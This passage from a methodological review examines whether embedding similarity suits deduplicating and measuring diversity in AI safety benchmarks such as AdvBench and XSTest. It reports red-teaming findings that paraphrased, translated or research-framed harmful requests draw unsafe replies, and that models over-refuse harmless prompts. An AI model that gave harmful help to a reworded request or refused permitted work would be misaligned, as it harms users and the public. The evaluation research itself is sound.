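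The theorem covers one family of scores for single texts, so even it would not establish the broader claim that no representation-free score exists. Benchmark builders don't need that claim, because the same 100 prompts have Vendi Scores of 86 and 6.4 with different encoders, which shows that an embedding-based score can depend on the encoder.

In the paper's measurements, rankings of texts by a single coordinate had correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 across three encoders, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for rankings by the combined scores. This suggests that reporting the components separately is safer than combining them into one number. The three encoders were MPNet and two versions of MiniLM, and less closely related encoders might agree less.

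### How red-teaming papers report diversity

Recent red-teaming work still relies on mean pairwise distance. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another and tested whether its attacks became more alike. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 AdvBench requests. Tava used a BGE encoder to compute the mean cosine distance among the attacks on each request, summed these means, and divided the sum by the same sum for the untrained attacker. The ratio was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs, below the 0.75 threshold Tava had set in advance for a loss of diversity.

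Dividing by a baseline corrects for the encoder's scale, since the ratio would stay the same if another encoder halved every distance. But it doesn't help when the encoder responds to something other than the kind of attack. In two of the runs, attacks became about twice as long, and even before training, BGE had placed long attacks closer together than short ones. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the ratio rose to between 0.68 and 0.72, and every run's confidence interval extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1. Some narrowing therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain. Tava used only one encoder, and another might put the ratio on the other side of the threshold.

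Other researchers mainly use diversity measures that need no encoder. *ASPIRE* (2026) reports how evenly successful attacks are spread over named categories. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) has a language model rewrite prompts from the viewpoint of different personas. It uses word overlap as its main diversity measure, to match earlier work, and also reports embedding distances. However, word overlap counts a request in new words as diverse even if the harm is the same.

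## Whether distance follows wording or harm

Every threshold and diversity score depends on which prompts an encoder places close together. If distance follows wording more than harm, a coverage measure can group a harmful prompt with a harmless one because they share words, as with "What's the best way to gut a human?" and the same question about a fish. It can also place two prompts about the same harm far apart because they share few words, for example a question about how best to bully someone and a request for a sarcastic remark that will hurt someone's feelings.

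Both examples come from Kim and colleagues, whose 2024 experiments were an early attempt to measure these errors on safety prompts. Deduplication deletes distinct tests if the embedding model places different prompts close together. It also keeps repeats that the model places far apart, which raises the benchmark's diversity score without adding a risk. If a harmless twin is closer to a prompt than a true repeat is, no distance threshold can keep the twin and remove the repeat.

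### Harmful prompts and their harmless twins

XSTest is a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Evaluators use it to test for over-refusal, where a model refuses requests it should answer. The prompts fall into ten types, and most come with a harmful counterpart. Kim and colleagues wrote the 50 missing counterparts and used their eleven encoders to compute the normalized similarity of all 250 pairs, on the scale where random pairs average 0.

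| Type | What makes one twin harmless | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| History | It asks for facts, not a biased opinion | 0.637 |
| Context | The act takes place in a game or sport | 0.592 |
| Discrimination, group | The group is nonsensical, such as black olives | 0.531 |
| Definition | It asks what the harmful thing is | 0.520 |
| Privacy, fictional | The person is a fictional character | 0.503 |
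| Target | The act has a harmless target, such as a fish | 0.486 |
| Homonym | The alarming word has another meaning, as in killing a Python process | 0.419 |
| Privacy, public | The information is public, such as the White House's address | 0.386 |
| Discrimination, action | The action is nonsensical, such as breathing underwater | 0.371 |
| Figurative language | The alarming word is a figure of speech, as in killing time | 0.359 |

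One context pair consists of a request for the best way to steal a car and the same request with "in GTA 4", a video game, added. Most encoders placed the two very close together. The game setting makes the second request harmless, but both prompts are about stealing cars.

The encoders seem to respond more to a change of topic than to a change in whether a request is acceptable. The twins about killing time and killing people at an airport have different topics, so they end up further apart than the twins about why Hitler attacked Poland and why he was right to, which share a topic. However, Kim and colleagues didn't control how many words the twins share, so some of the difference between types may come from wording.

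Converted back to raw cosines, the results for SBERT-all, the general-purpose version of MPNet, average about 0.73 for history pairs and 0.69 for context pairs. With ST5-Base, the averages are 0.91 and 0.90. Deduplication at a threshold of 0.8 would keep both prompts in the average pair of every type under SBERT-all but remove one under ST5-Base.

However, a threshold of 0.8 is too loose for ST5-Base. At the stricter 0.94, its average pairs would also be kept. The danger is greatest for unusually close pairs and for loose thresholds, such as the 0.7 that Kumar and colleagues used with a Sentence-BERT encoder.

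Losing the harmless prompt from a similarly worded pair matters because a benchmark with only harmful prompts gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. The usual rules for choosing which duplicate to keep ignore harm, so which prompt remains is largely a matter of luck. A builder who already has labels can avoid this by deduplicating the harmful and harmless prompts separately. A cluster map has a similar weakness, since it may show a question about a video game as coverage of car theft.

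### Whether prompts about one harm end up together

Kim and colleagues' second experiment used Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 prompts that a model should refuse, sorted into twelve types of harm. For each prompt, they found the ten prompts with the most similar embeddings and counted how many had the same type. They call the average of this share over a type C its Categorical Purity:

CP(C) = (1/|C|) × Σ (neighbours of p that belong to C) / 10, summed over all prompts p in C

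A purity of 1 means that every prompt involves the same type of harm as its ten nearest neighbours. Purity was highest for requests for personal information, followed by stereotypes, and lowest for disinformation and hate speech. The order of the categories was similar across encoders.

Kim and colleagues conclude that encoders capture what privacy requests have in common even when the wording differs, but their examples make this less certain. One prompt asks for an employee's email address and another for a co-worker's phone number, and several of the stereotype prompts ask why all members of some group have a bad trait. These prompts share a sentence pattern as well as a harm, so an encoder whose distances followed wording could also give them high purity.

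The low scores are ambiguous too. The disinformation category includes a rumour about 5G, a fake article about a competitor, and a request to post the same comment on thousands of websites. These prompts have little in common besides the label. Do-Not-Answer also has two other categories about false information. A prompt whose neighbours come from either of these categories lowers the purity of its own, even though its placement is arguably sensible.

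Category size also affects purity. If the embeddings were random, a category with 200 of the 939 prompts would have a purity of about 0.21, and one with 50 would have about 0.05. Purity is therefore better for comparing encoders on one category than for comparing categories with each other.

The uneven results still matter for diversity scores. A hundred disinformation prompts would probably look more varied than a hundred privacy prompts, partly because "disinformation" is a broader label. A benchmark builder who used distance to decide where to add prompts could conclude that disinformation needed fewer.

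### Varying wording and meaning separately

Neither experiment changes wording and harm independently. Frias (2026) came close to doing so with short software and clinical texts in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. The paper aimed to audit programs that use a cosine threshold to decide whether two texts still mean the same thing.

Each starting text has four variants, which either keep or reverse its decision and share either many or few of its words. An invented example would start with "Refuse any request for the patient's home address":

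| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | Refuse every request for the patient's home address | Nobody may be told where this person lives |
| **Opposite decision** | Grant any request for the patient's home address | Tell callers where this person lives if they ask |

Frias measured lexical overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. Both variants in the first column of the example have an overlap of 0.78 with the starting text, and both in the second column have none. A difference in cosine between the two variants in a column therefore can't come from overlap.

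The test set has 80 pairs, built from ten starting texts for each of two tasks, one about hypotheses and one about constraints. Frias ran nine configurations of seven encoders on it and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair that should have a high cosine scores above a randomly chosen pair that should have a low one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the order is always wrong.

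Every configuration scored between 0.975 and 1.000 at distinguishing pairs with many shared words from pairs with few. Scores for distinguishing the same decision from the opposite one, with word overlap held equal, ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, and the medians on the two tasks were 0.740 and 0.728. Cosine similarity therefore tracked wording almost perfectly but meaning only moderately, and how well it tracked meaning varied widely between encoders.

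This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much wording dominates, because Frias made the difference in overlap very large. With a much smaller difference, the scores for wording fell to between 0.62 and 0.93, with medians of about 0.72 and 0.74, practically the same as the medians for meaning. Wording seems to dominate mainly when two texts say the same thing in completely different words.

### Why an unmatched test makes encoders look inverted

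People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they restate it by writing a new sentence. In Frias's texts, natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for full restatements. In a test set written the natural way, texts with opposite meanings therefore have more similar wording than texts with the same meaning.

Suppose an encoder lowers the cosine by 0.05 when the decision is reversed and by 0.30 when most of the words change:

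| | Same decision | Opposite decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Many shared words** | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| **Few shared words** | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Within each row, the pair with the same decision always has the higher cosine, so this encoder has an AUROC of 1 on a matched test. An unmatched test compares the reversal that shares many words (0.90) with the restatement that shares few (0.65). The reversal always has the higher cosine in this test, so the AUROC is 0.

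Frias imitated an unmatched test by using only those two kinds of pair. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of configuration and task, and never above 0.040. On matched pairs that shared many words, the best two of the nine configurations scored far higher. BGE scored 0.900 and 0.790 on the two tasks, and an encoder called mxbai scored 0.895 and 0.820. The low unmatched scores therefore don't show that encoders get negation backwards. Frias reports having drawn the wrong conclusion from unmatched comparisons twice during the study.

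The unmatched test is a poor measure of what an encoder can detect, but it may predict well what deduplication will do. A harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart often differ by a word or two, while a language model that rewrites a prompt for variety may change nearly all of it. With the invented encoder above and a threshold of 0.85, deduplication would delete the harmless counterpart and keep the reworded prompt, even though the reworded prompt repeats the original request.

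A similar failure occurred when Frias ran the duplicate filter from LangChain, a library for building AI agents, at its default threshold of 0.95. The filter dropped the disagreeing document between 20% and 90% of the time. No single threshold suited both pairs that shared many words and pairs that shared few, and the best thresholds for the two differed by a median of 0.26.

### A deployed check that caught nothing

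Frias also audited a working system's check for rewritten instructions that no longer mean the same as the original. The check caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning. One edit turned an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it. The two instructions had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the check raises an alarm only below 0.60.

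The result of 0 out of 56 reflects the threshold more than the encoder, because the lowest cosine for any of these edits was 0.83. The check also passed all 15 rewrites that kept the meaning, and it would have passed almost anything on the same subject.

A better threshold would have helped very little, though. Even after Frias tuned it on the test data, balanced accuracy was at most 0.58. Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad edits caught and the share of good rewrites passed, so approving everything scores 0.50. The check was worst at noticing changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "should" in place of "must". Its performance on negation was nearer to chance.

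These results come from small sets of texts. The matched test has only ten pairs for each combination of decision and overlap, and most of the confidence intervals for individual scores include chance. BGE's score of 0.900 has an interval from 0.73 to 1.00. A single annotator labelled the pairs, and one language model generated the texts in one style. None of the texts are benchmark prompts, so the exact scores may not carry over to safety benchmarks. The explanation for the inversion depends less on the sample, since it follows from how the pairs are chosen.

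### Roles, negations and quantities

Larger studies have tested specific changes to a text that keep most of its words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but means something else. An encoder succeeds if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

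Two large encoders, based on Qwen3 and Gemma 3, almost always succeeded when the distractor named a different person or place. They did much worse on 4,752 sets of image captions with subtler changes, such as a change to only an attribute (closed pizza boxes instead of open ones) or only a relation (a motorcycle parked outside a building instead of inside it).

Many safety prompts depend on this kind of relation. "How can I tell if my partner is tracking my phone?" and "How can I track my partner's phone?" involve the same people and the same act, but the first comes from a possible stalking victim and the second from a possible stalker. If the caption results carry over, an encoder would distinguish phone tracking from car tracking better than it would distinguish these two questions.

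Negating a sentence also keeps most of its words. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example of a headline about polar bear DNA helping to fight obesity. One version of GTE gave the headline a similarity of 0.82 to a close paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation. Over the whole test set, ten encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

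This looks much better than Frias's unmatched results, although Cao didn't match word overlap either. The likely reason is that Cao's paraphrases came from a standard similarity dataset, where close paraphrases often share many words. A negation is therefore compared with a light rewording rather than a completely new sentence.

It's also debatable whether a high similarity between a sentence and its negation is an error. Cao points out that the guidelines for human similarity ratings are mostly about topic. An encoder that matches those ratings may be doing what its developers wanted, even if this makes it less suitable for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

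Quantities have an objectively correct order, so embeddings of them can be checked against it. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) embedded short phrases such as "5 meters" with 24 encoders and checked whether closer amounts had more similar embeddings. The encoders ordered 68% of comparisons correctly on average, and the best reached 75%, while random guessing would get 50%. MPNet and a small Qwen3 encoder both placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, probably because of the shared ".5".

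In a separate test with random numbers, similarity followed the digits more closely than the numerical value for 19 of the 24 encoders. The margin was sometimes small. For MPNet, the rank correlation was 0.28 with the digits and 0.26 with the value.

A prompt about taking 2 tablets of a painkiller and one about taking 20 carry very different risks. If an embedding model places them close together, deduplication could remove an important test. The problem may be worse in full prompts than in Opitz and Michail's short phrases, because a number makes up less of the text.

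### One approach in many wordings

There is less direct evidence on harms that people reword completely. The closest comes from mathematics. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether diversity scores reflect different ways of solving a problem. People judged whether the solutions in each of 80 pairs, all correct, used the same approach. Two independent annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs, so the distinction is fairly clear.

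Lee and colleagues then reworded the solutions without changing the approach. Even light changes, such as rearranging an equation, put solutions with the same approach further apart than unaltered solutions with different approaches. This was true for both cosine distance and a measure based on shared word pairs.

They also tested whether the scores could identify which of two sets of four solutions used more approaches. The scores did well when one set had one approach and the other had two, but much worse with two against three or three against four. Four other encoders gave the same pattern. If safety prompts behave similarly, a diversity score might distinguish a benchmark that covers one harm from one that covers two, but be little help in detecting whether a benchmark that already covers several has gained another.

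Solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, so the approach can have little effect on the distance between their embeddings. On a typical problem, an average word in a solution appeared in about 61% of the correct solutions. Many AdvBench prompts share the same opening, which creates a similar problem. But most safety prompts are much shorter than a worked solution, so the request itself makes up more of the text.

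Rewarding varied embeddings during training gave mixed results. Lee and colleagues counted the distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions from each model:

| Training | Model with 3 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Correct answers only | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Correct answers and varied embeddings | 1.85 | 1.51 |

The reward slightly increased the number of approaches in the smaller model and reduced it in the larger one. But in Wang and colleagues' red-teaming experiments, searching for varied embeddings filled more of a grid of risks and attack styles. Embedding distance may be a better guide to broad topics and styles than to different approaches within one topic.

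### Harm as a small part of the distance

An embedding may contain information about harm that cosine similarity mostly hides, because all the entries count equally. Cao tested this idea for negation by giving each entry k its own weight:

wₖ = exp(a·vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a·vⱼ)

Here vₖ is how much more entry k adds, on average, to a text's similarity with its paraphrase than to its similarity with its negation, rescaled so that the largest value is 1. The number a controls how strongly the weights favour entries with a high vₖ.

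Cao tried this on a harder test that combines negations with antonyms and has three possible answers. With weights fitted on 200 examples, the average accuracy of eight encoders rose from 59% to 74%. The embeddings already contained the information, but ordinary cosine similarity gave it too little influence. Weights fitted only on simple negations raised accuracy by about two points, so a benchmark builder would need examples of the specific distinction that matters.

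The same approach helped little with quantity. When Opitz and Michail trained a linear model to predict differences in quantity from the embeddings, the average share of correctly ordered comparisons rose only from 67% to 68%.

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether distance tracks harm. It averages the embeddings of known safe responses and treats closeness to this average as a sign of safety. On two human-labeled datasets, this method had an AUROC between 0.457 and 0.545, which is roughly chance. Scoring responses by length alone gave 0.529 and 0.595.

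The rule can fail even when safe and unsafe responses have different embeddings. Let μₛ and μᵤ be the averages of the safe and unsafe embeddings, all of length 1. The expected difference in score between a safe response and an unsafe one is

(‖μₛ‖² − μᵤ · μₛ) / ‖μₛ‖

Unsafe responses can be more similar, on average, to the "safe" direction than safe responses are. Suppose the average safe embedding, μₛ, and the average unsafe embedding, μᵤ, point in the same direction, but μₛ has length 0.50 and μᵤ has length 0.55 because the unsafe responses are more tightly bunched. Unsafe responses then have an average similarity of 0.55 to the "safe" direction, compared with 0.50 for safe ones. In Kadadekar's human-labelled data, the two averages pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines between 0.947 and 0.999.

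Scoring the same embeddings along the difference μₛ − μᵤ raised the AUROC to between 0.588 and 0.738. So the embeddings contain information about safety, but finding it requires both safe and unsafe examples. A prompt's distance from a collection of safe prompts is therefore unlikely to be a good measure of its harm, although Kadadekar studied responses rather than prompts.

Kadadekar also found that embeddings can look better at detecting unsafe responses than they are if the test doesn't compare safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts. On all of BeaverTails, a score based only on the prompt predicted whether the response was unsafe with an AUROC of 0.679 to 0.731. On prompts that had received both safe and unsafe responses, the AUROC fell to between 0.522 and 0.548, because much of the score's performance on the full dataset came from detecting risky topics.

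*Reflex-Guard* (2026) screens prompts with a classifier trained on BGE embeddings. The classifier wrongly flagged 5.4% of benign prompts, which its developers take as a sign that the embeddings capture intent and not only keywords. A low false-positive rate supports that interpretation only if the benign prompts contain the same alarming words as the harmful ones.

A trained classifier can give more weight to the embedding entries that matter, which plain cosine similarity can't do. The developers report that presenting a harmful request as research or education moves its embedding towards those of benign prompts. A change of framing could therefore make one harm appear as two separate harms on a map of the embeddings.

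### What changes with the encoder

Every encoder in these studies responded strongly to wording, and all 24 in Opitz and Michail's study were weak on quantities. The ability to detect a change of meaning varied much more. Five of the encoders appear in both the negation and the quantity tests, which makes it possible to compare their accuracy:

| Encoder | Simple negation (chance 50%) | Negation with antonyms (chance 33%) | Quantities (chance 50%) |
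|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 71% | 31% | 72% |
| E5, large | 77% | 61% | 70% |
| BGE, large | 80% | 65% | 68% |
| mxbai | 84% | 66% | 68% |
| Multilingual E5, large, with instructions | 76% | 69% | 75% |

MPNet did worst on negation but better than most on quantities, while mxbai did best on simple negation and worst on quantities. A builder who chose an encoder because it handled one kind of change well could easily end up with one that handles another kind poorly.

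Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off. LLM2vec-Mistral, an encoder built on a language model, was the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless versions that GPT-4 wrote, but only average at grouping prompts by type of harm. Its similarity score for the context pairs from XSTest was 0.43, compared with 0.65 for SBERT-all. Its score for the history pairs was 0.65, only slightly lower than SBERT-all's 0.70.

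An encoder's size doesn't reliably predict how well it will do. Larger versions of ST5 did better on both of Kim and colleagues' tasks, but the largest of three Qwen3 encoders did the worst of the three on quantities. Scores on general leaderboards aren't reliable predictors either. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and LLM2vec-Llama3 did very well on those leaderboards but had lower average purity than the much smaller ST5-Base.

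A builder can test candidate encoders by taking a few dozen prompts from the benchmark and writing four variants of each, as Frias did, with the harm kept or removed and the wording close to the original or distant from it. Someone else should write a second set. When Frias combined cosine similarity with lexical overlap to decide whether two texts agreed, balanced accuracy was 0.75 on the project's own texts but 0.53 on texts from a separate writing session.

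## What is lost when near-duplicate prompts are removed

Removing a near-duplicate prompt loses no information if the tested model responds to it the same way as to the prompt that stays. But if the model refuses the kept prompt and answers the deleted one, the benchmark may lose its only evidence of a failure. Embedding similarity can't show whether the responses will differ, because that depends on the tested model. Golchin and Wetter, who found that only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, assumed that one prompt per group is enough.

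### The case for removing repeats

Repeats give some requests too much weight. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, of which 40 are versions of one phishing request and the other 60 are all different. A model that answers every version of the phishing request and refuses everything else has an unsafe rate of 40%, although it fails on only one of 61 distinct requests.

Repeats also make a score look more precise than it is. The usual correction is to calculate an effective sample size:

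n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the average number in each group of related prompts, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike a model's results are within a group. ρ is 1 if the results in each group are identical and 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that even a weak correlation matters. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, 1,000 prompts are worth about 290 independent ones.

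The correction can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, has several thousand questions, with about 45 variants for each underlying rule. The average ρ was 0.90, so the effective sample size was about 130. The margin of error grew from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5, too wide to separate three leading models that scored within a point of one another.

The value of ρ also indicates how much information deduplication would lose. If ρ is 1, deleting all but one prompt from each group loses nothing, but if ρ is close to 0, the supposed repeats are nearly as informative as new prompts. The case for removal therefore depends on how consistently models respond to different versions of a request.

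### One request in five forms

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this consistency in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They took 370 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and expressed each in five ways, or surface forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. They prepared every version in advance, so all five models received identical text.

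Another model, Claude, labelled each reply by whether it gave usable harmful help. A person labelled 185 of the replies without seeing Claude's labels, and the two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Kappa stayed above 0.8 for replies in English, Chinese and the mixture.

The table shows the percentage of requests that got an unsafe reply. The second column averages the rates for the five forms, and the last column counts a request if any of its forms got an unsafe reply.

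| Model | Original wording | Average of five forms | Worst single form | At least one form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

No form was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared each of the four new forms with the original on each model, and only six of the 20 differences were statistically significant. In most of those six, the new form got fewer unsafe replies. The tests could have missed moderate effects, because few requests changed outcome in any one comparison.

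However, different requests failed in different forms. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the 370 requests got a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in another form. On average, testing a single form caught 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five forms, ranging from 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Testing three forms caught 85%.

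How much deduplication loses depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Keeping one form of each request at random wouldn't change the expected average rate of harmful responses, which is about 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it would make the estimate less precise. But it would miss nearly two thirds of the requests on which that model can fail, which makes the benchmark much less useful for finding out whether a persistent user could get a harmful answer.

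Zhou and colleagues call the original wording an optimistic estimate of safety. This is true for the worst case but not for the average, since for three of the five models the original wording got more unsafe replies than the five forms did on average.

### How much of the difference is noise

Adding more forms of each request can only raise the number of requests that fail in at least one form, so random variation could explain part of the increase. To check, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, with randomness set to its minimum. The wording changed in 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated replies, but neither model went from a safe reply to an unsafe one on any request. They didn't run this check on the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap.

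The check also can't rule out judging errors that depend on the form. If Claude wrongly marked 1% of safe replies as unsafe, independently for each form, the four extra forms would add nearly four percentage points to the last column. GPT-4o agreed with Claude on 95.2% of the 250 replies it also judged, so errors of this size are possible. The measured rates can also depend on the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that the measured rate of harmful replies to copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across 12 versions of a judge's instructions. Zhou and colleagues used the same instructions for every form, so their comparisons between forms should be more reliable than the absolute rates.

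Changes in meaning explain little of the result. Claude judged that 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions kept the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions did. Excluding the versions that did not keep it lowered the share of requests with at least one unsafe reply from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and made no difference for two other models.

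Three of the four new forms relied on the same machine-translation tools, so they may resemble one another more than independently written versions would. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the 53% figure as describing only these five forms, not rewording in general.

They also repeated the experiment with the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. Models answered between 6% and 18% of them in the original wording but refused them in another form. The harmless prompts cover different topics from the harmful ones, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but rewording seems to make models less consistent in both directions. Deduplicating an over-refusal benchmark could hide failures just as easily.

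All five models are well behind the current best, but the safety of newer models' responses still seems to depend on wording. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On average, models responded safely to all five paraphrases of a request only 53% of the time. In some of the remaining sets, all five replies were unsafe, so wording didn't change the outcome, and wording probably matters most for ambiguous requests like these.

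Results on individual prompts can change in opposite directions while the overall rate stays the same, as mostly happened in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studied which of several problems models choose to deal with first. Paraphrasing 262 prompts caused no reliable change in the overall results of four models, but results on individual prompts could still have changed.

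### Whether an encoder would have merged the forms

The 53% figure from Zhou and colleagues is not an estimate of what deduplication loses. They didn't embed their prompts, so their results don't show how many of the five forms a particular encoder and threshold would have deleted. Encoders often place heavily reworded texts far apart, so a strict threshold might have kept most of the five. It would mainly delete light rewordings, which models may treat more consistently.

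In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) measured both how similar prompts were and whether models refused them. They collected about 10,000 harmless prompts, consisting of originals and paraphrases with a MiniLM similarity of at least 0.60 to the original. For each prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it answered. Some refused prompts had an average similarity above 0.9 to these five, so removing near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.9 could have deleted the only prompt in the group that the model refused.

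This shows that high similarity doesn't guarantee the same response, but not how often the responses differ. Mistral 7B, their main example, refused fewer than 5% of the prompts. If refusals were equally common among very similar prompts, the responses could differ in at most about 10% of pairs. They identified refusals by looking for words such as "sorry" and "can't". Zhou and colleagues found that a similar keyword method missed most of the less explicit refusals.

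Studies outside safety suggest that similarity between prompts' text only weakly predicts whether models perform similarly on them. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested whether prompts with similar embeddings had similar patterns of results across 8 to 14 models on four general benchmarks. The relationship was significant for only one benchmark, which tests news summaries. On a benchmark of logical inference, the prompts' similarity didn't predict the results, but the similarity of people's written explanations for the models' errors did. Most pairs in this analysis were unrelated, though, so it provides little evidence about pairs above a typical deduplication threshold.

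*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared whole tasks instead of single prompts. Among 23 cybersecurity tasks, pairs with more similar questions tended to produce more similar rankings of ten models, but the correlation was only 0.52. Question similarity therefore accounted for about 27% of the variation in agreement between rankings, and this estimate is imprecise because it rests on so few models.

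Zhou and colleagues have released their prompts and labels, so someone could now test directly how similarity relates to outcome. Each request has five forms, which gives ten pairs per request and 3,700 pairs for each model. A researcher could embed the prompts with several encoders, group the pairs by similarity, and count how often the two forms in a pair got different outcomes in each group. Deduplication would lose almost no information about outcomes above any similarity where they almost never differed.

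### Pairs that are not duplicates

Deduplication can also delete a prompt that isn't a duplicate. *CuraWeb* measured this error on web text by having GPT-4o judge pairs in narrow bands of cosine similarity, and used the results to choose an encoder, EmbeddingGemma. The middle column below shows the rate of false positives, meaning matches that GPT-4o didn't consider duplicates.

| Cosine similarity | False positives, single match | False positives, several matches required |
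|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

More than a third of the matches were wrong, even among pages with nearly identical embeddings. The error rates may be high partly because the developers had already removed pages with almost the same text, which would leave the harder cases. Benchmark prompts are also much shorter than web pages, so the exact rates may not apply to them.

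The error rate depended on the encoder. With Jina v3, false positives exceeded 40% in the high-similarity bands because the encoder gave too much weight to how a text begins. An encoder with this bias would be a poor choice for AdvBench, where many prompts begin the same way.

The last column shows the developers' remedy, which gives each match two to eight points, depending on its similarity, and deletes a document only if its points total more than ten. Two matches above 0.98 are enough, but it takes six between 0.90 and 0.92. This suits web pages that have many near-duplicates. In a small benchmark, it would keep a prompt that has only one exact copy, because a single match adds at most eight points.

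### What tends to disappear

Deduplication changes a benchmark's balance if these errors affect some kinds of prompt more than others, as they do with images. Slyman and colleagues deduplicated FACET, a set of photographs of people with labels for perceived gender, skin tone and age, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the share of images that depict people outside the largest group.

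| Images | Gender | Skin tone | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 32.92% | 51.28% | 44.74% |
| After SemDeDup | 31.91% | 50.46% | 43.62% |
| After FairDeDup | 32.29% | 51.06% | 44.06% |

SemDeDup reduced each of the three shares by only about one percentage point. From each group of duplicates, FairDeDup keeps the image that best matches the description of people least represented so far. It recovered a little over a third of the loss for gender and nearly three quarters for skin tone. But it needs a list of the descriptions to protect (Slyman and colleagues used 110), so a benchmark builder would have to name the risks or groups that matter before deduplicating. It also relies on an encoder to recognize them, so it inherits that encoder's biases.

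After SemDeDup removed half of a much larger training set, the trained model's average gap in accuracy between recognizing the occupations of masculine-looking and feminine-looking people grew by 9%, but the gaps between age groups shrank slightly.

There is less evidence for text, but *CuraWeb* reports how the mix of topics changed. Semantic deduplication reduced the collection from 7.97 billion documents to 6.42 billion, and the share about science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) fell from 25.11% to 19.49%. By these figures, deduplication removed about 37% of the STEM documents and 13% of the rest.

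Some of the technical documents were probably real duplicates, such as calculator pages that differ only in their numbers. Others may have been distinct pages that shared specialist vocabulary, which the developers identify as a risk. Prompts about chemistry or hacking also share a lot of vocabulary, so a safety benchmark could lose a disproportionate number of them.

Deduplication can be uneven without losing much information. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) found that removing exact copies affected some language editions much more than others, but most of the deleted articles were placeholders with little information. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined a filter that deleted pages for containing blocklisted words rather than for being duplicates. It removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English, which shows that a cleaning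 rule can remove much of a group's text without mentioning the group. A benchmark builder can check whether deduplication does the same by comparing the mix of risks and dialects before and after.

### Keeping the repeats and correcting the score

Builders can correct for the extra weight of near-duplicates without deleting them by averaging the results within each group of near-duplicates and then averaging the groups. In the earlier example, the 40 phishing prompts would count as one request, and the unsafe rate would fall from 40% to 1.6%. If the model answered only ten of the 40, the group would count as a quarter of a failure, whereas deleting 39 of the prompts would make it count as either a full failure or none.

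The choice of weights can change which model looks best. Ailem and colleagues grouped prompts by how models performed on them and tried several ways of weighting the groups, and some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. Two of these schemes don't correct for repetition, because they adjust the weights within a group but leave the group's total weight proportional to its size. A group of 40 phishing prompts would still count 40 times as much as a prompt in a group by itself.

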